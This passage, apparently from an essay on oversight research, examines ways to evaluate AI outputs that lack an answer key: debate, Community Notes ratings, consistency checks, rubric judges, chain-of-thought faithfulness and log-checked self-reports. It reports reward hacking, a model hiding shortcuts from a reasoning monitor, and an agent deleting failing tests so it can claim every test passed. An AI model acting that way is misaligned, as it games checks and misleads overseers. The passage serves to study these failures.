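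$$\frac{1.5^{\beta}}{1+1.5^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. This is 60% at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=5$ and 98% at $\beta=10$. Someone who asked the last model would get a nearly unanimous answer to a question that had split the raters 60 to 40. A panel with the opposite majority would have produced the opposite model.

### Research that nobody can test

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He is mainly concerned with research on making AI systems behave safely and as intended. In "number-go-up" work, researchers try to improve a score, such as a model's error in predicting text. What he calls normal science usually lacks a single score, but researchers keep correcting their ideas through experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy,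 futurism and some political debate, people can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on the tests available when someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. A claim about the distant future does count, because its outcome will arrive too late to help anyone judge it. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because experts go on disagreeing for so long. He is more optimistic about using AI for empirical safety research, and suggests using that research to improve the methods for judging conceptual work.

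The optimistic half has some support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten known kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and it calls the benchmark and audit measurements proxies for how a model would behave in real use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers have nothing better than proxies, because they can't observe in advance whether a deployed model will misbehave. Inferring safety from proxies is a judgement, and experts may disagree about it.

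In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter objected that normal science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds for how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. According to the commenter, the shorter figure measures how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells, so the people who quoted it as the reabsorption time had made an unstated false assumption.

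Carlsmith answered that once somebody proposes this explanation, scientists can probably test it. The commenter was not convinced and gave a second example, which seems to me the stronger objection. A researcher might ask a model whether a paper is missing an important idea. If the model names one, the researcher can usually check whether it matters, but there is nothing to check if the model replies that the paper looks good.

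Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding models had the same problem. Depending on how they were rewarded, they either approved everything or reported bugs in sound programs. A model trained to review research could plausibly fail in both ways, and its developers would find the right reward harder to set because they couldn't label a set of papers as complete.

Some philosophical questions may not have a correct answer. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their existing moral practices to this case in several ways and reach different verdicts, and he doubts that one of these ways is objectively right. People may still care which way a model chooses, because they want it to reason as they would on reflection. If he is right, rewards on such questions can teach a model a style of reasoning,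 but they can't teach it the correct answer because there isn't one.

### Ratings that count only across a divide

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. This system, Community Notes, publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title. Software predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

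$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the user tends to be. The software infers $f_u$, the user's viewpoint, from past ratings, and $f_n$ is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and a note generally needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.4.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.4, all users are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety users at +1 give a note the top rating, and ten at −1 give it zero. Its average rating is 0.9, but the equation fits these ratings with $f_n=0.5$ and $i_n=0.1$, so X doesn't publish it. A second note gets 0.9 from both sides. Its average is the same, but $f_n$ is 0 and $i_n$ is 0.5, so it passes. (The real software also shrinks its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

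The best evidence that such notes are accurate comes from medicine. Allen, Desai and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. They could check these notes against medical research, whereas in a dispute over "voter suppression" they would have had only other opinions to check against.

X began allowing AI systems to propose notes in 2025, while people continued to rate them. An earlier experiment, *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), suggests that AI writers can do very well under this rule. A language model combined existing notes into many drafts, and a second model, trained on millions of past ratings, chose the draft most likely to appeal to people with different views. Across 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen draft to the best existing note 75.2% of the time, but this doesn't show that the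 AI's notes were more accurate.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training AI writers on the ratings, and acknowledged that these writers might learn to produce persuasive but inaccurate notes. Cross-viewpoint ratings measure agreement between groups that usually disagree. This filters out one-sided appeals, but a note can still pass if it repeats a misconception both sides share, or fail if it is true but one side rejects it. When the sides never agree, no note passes, so the method gives little guidance on the most disputed descriptions.

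### Debate before a judge

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question. Each reads the other's argument and replies, usually for several rounds. A judge who knows less than the debaters then picks a winner, and the developer can use that verdict as a reward. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

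The best-known experiment is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could read a short story, while the judges saw only a question about it, two possible answers and the debate. Software marked the debaters' quotations as genuine when they matched the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

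In this experiment, a lying debater could choose a misleading quotation from the story but couldn't invent one without the judge noticing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate more widely. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When both had the same information, as in mathematics and logic questions, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

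Philosophy is more like the second case, since no hidden text contains the answer. Carlsmith makes a similar point about expertise, arguing that a large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even after breaking it into small tasks and listening to AI systems debate it.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested a debate-based judge on difficult conceptual questions. The judge scored answers for three faults: hiding conceptual confusion, avoiding offence at the expense of evidence, and repeating common wisdom. After calibration on three human-labelled examples, its scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings. The researchers compare this with the correlation between two panels that reviewed the same papers in a conference experiment, which they print as 5.8, presumably meaning 0.58. The debate judge was the best of about a dozen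 designs, so its correlation with human ratings may be partly due to luck. The researchers don't know whether the correlation would hold if they trained a model to score well with the judge.

These judges all reward whatever persuades them, which is close to the truth when they can check the decisive argument themselves but may be far from it when they can't.

Carlsmith suggests ways to test debate on conceptual work, even though such work has no answer key. Researchers could put a subtle mistake into a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and see whether a debate helps them find it. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers know what a planted mistake is, but it may be easier to find than a confusion the whole field shares.

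### Probabilities that can't all be right

A checker can sometimes find an error without knowing the truth. Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is that a general European war would have begun by the end of 1916 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo, and the model answers 0.7. When asked in a separate conversation about the end of 1920, it answers 0.6. Any war that began by the end of 1916 also began by the end of 1920, so the second probability can't be lower than the first.

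Changing both answers to 0.65 would lower their combined Brier penalty whatever would have happened.

| What would have happened | Penalty for 0.7 and 0.6 | Penalty for 0.65 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| War by the end of 1916 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| War between 1917 and 1920 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| No war by the end of 1920 | 0.850 | 0.845 |

This improves accuracy on a question that nobody can settle, but the gain is small in two of the three cases, and a model that answered 0.05 both times would also pass the consistency check. Consistency rules out some combinations of answers, but a model can still give any other combination, whether or not it is accurate.

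Another check compares a model's probability before and after it reasons. If the model weighs evidence properly, nobody should be able to predict from its starting probability alone which way it will move:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}\mid p_{\text{before}}\,]=0.$$

If reasoning tends to move a model's probabilities for claims further in the direction they already leaned, such as from 0.7 to 0.8 or from 0.3 to 0.2, the model has confirmation bias. Researchers can measure this with a simple regression, without knowing which claims are true. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers, which is good evidence that the test measures something related to truth. But a model that never changed its probabilities would also get a perfect score.

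The researchers also measured how well a separate model could predict each answer from the tested model's answers to other questions. More predictable models had higher ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), even after the researchers accounted for the length and style of the answers. This link with popularity is weak evidence of truthfulness on questions where outcomes are missing, because Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that validated moral claims, even invalid ones, in the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied.

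Consistency can also spread a mistake. The researchers made a model's answers more consistent by having it answer a set of questions, then repeatedly answer each one again with its other answers as examples. This made it less likely to sacrifice accuracy to avoid offence. But their own example of a model that doesn't seek the truth is a chatbot trained on church texts in 1543, which follows the Pope in rejecting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. Such a chatbot could make all its answers about astronomy agree and still be wrong about the Earth's orbit.

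Checking whether an answer helps predict new information would at least involve the outside world. The researchers gave a model's answer to a second model and measured whether that model then predicted related web search results more accurately. The method failed. Different predicting models disagreed about which answers helped, apparently because of accidental overlaps in wording. The scores also didn't correlate with LMArena ratings, but that matters less because a good measure of truth needn't match what people like.

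### Model judges with written criteria

A developer can list what a good answer should contain and have a language model award points for each item. For history or philosophy, the list can include considering the main objections, even if nobody knows which side is right. The result depends on the criteria. Bhattacharjee's team found that a rubric stressing empathy led to more inappropriate agreement than one that didn't.

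The most promising experiment, in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, rewards a model for coverage. The researchers took human writing from books, research papers and a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. They listed the considerations in each piece and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. If a person's argument about lowering the voting age contains eight considerations and the model mentions six, the reward is 0.75. The reward doesn't fall if the model raises a point the person missed or reaches a different conclusion.

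Training on this reward also greatly improved the model's performance on other subjects and on measures that the reward hadn't targeted. The trained model reasoned at much greater length and began to organise its answers as forecasts with explicit probabilities, although none of the training questions called for them. The researchers had the impression that it had become better at thinking of considerations, but not clearly better at judging them.

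The reward gives a score of 1 to an answer that lists the eight considerations along with twelve irrelevant or false ones, and a lower score to a careful answer that explains why six of the eight matter. Written criteria measure agreement with the people who wrote them, or in this case with people's views about what is relevant. Adding a criterion for accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because the judge then has to know which considerations are true.

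Developers also cannot assume that a model trained on one substitute will improve on the others. In the same experiments, about half of the tests on a different measure or subject showed no benefit or a decline. Training on other measures never improved forecast accuracy. Training on coverage (thinking of considerations) and then on Brier scores (weighing them) also worked poorly, although the two skills sound complementary.

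### What a model reports about its own reasoning

When a model writes "I chose B because the second paragraph contradicts A", it makes a claim about a computation that its user can't see. Researchers can see part of that computation with internal probes, but not enough to fully check the explanation. Raters can judge only whether the explanation sounds right.

Researchers can still test a self-report when they have arranged the cause themselves. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to some questions. If a model changed its answer to match a hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are old, but the method would work on new ones. Sarfati and colleagues used a similar method when they removed news articles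 from forecasting prompts.

A developer might try to improve matters by rewarding reasoning that looks honest, or penalising reasoning that describes cheating. Google has published an account of what can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The figures appear in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

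| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | 61% fewer |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | 26% more |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The model therefore wrote about shortcuts much less while apparently taking more of them. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number it took without writing about them roughly quadrupled ($1.26\times 36.4/11.2\approx 4.1$). Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked.

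Google also examined a comparable run in which the reward was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The comparison involves only one run of each kind, and the runs may have differed in other ways. But the result agrees with earlier work by Baker and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, in which training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid the cheating without eliminating it.

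Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that another common training penalty, for drifting from the starting model, led a model to describe an honest attempt at the problem in its reasoning while it cheated. The starting model would probably have reasoned about how to solve the problem, and the penalty may have preserved that style of reasoning after the behaviour changed.

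### Reports that a log can check

Other self-reports are easy to check. If a coding agent writes "I ran the test suite and all 14 tests passed", the session log shows whether it ran the command and what the output was. The same goes for claims that it opened a cited page, changed only one file or stopped before deleting anything. Software can compare such claims with the log in seconds, so a developer could use the result as a reward, just like a test result.

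Similarly, Google could measure silent shortcuts because the solutions contained evidence of cheating even when the reasoning didn't mention it. That evidence shows what the model did, but not why. A log can confirm that an agent ran the tests, but not the agent's claim that it ran them because it doubted its own code.

Rewarding a model for accurately reporting its logged actions would probably make those reports more accurate. But Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that honesty about claims developers can check need not carry over to claims they can't. A model might learn to report correctly which commands it ran but still make up its reasons for running them.

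Even reports that can be checked need careful wording. An agent can delete the 13 tests that fail, run the remaining one and truthfully write that all the tests passed. To catch this, the checker has to compare the tests in the final run with those that existed when the agent started.
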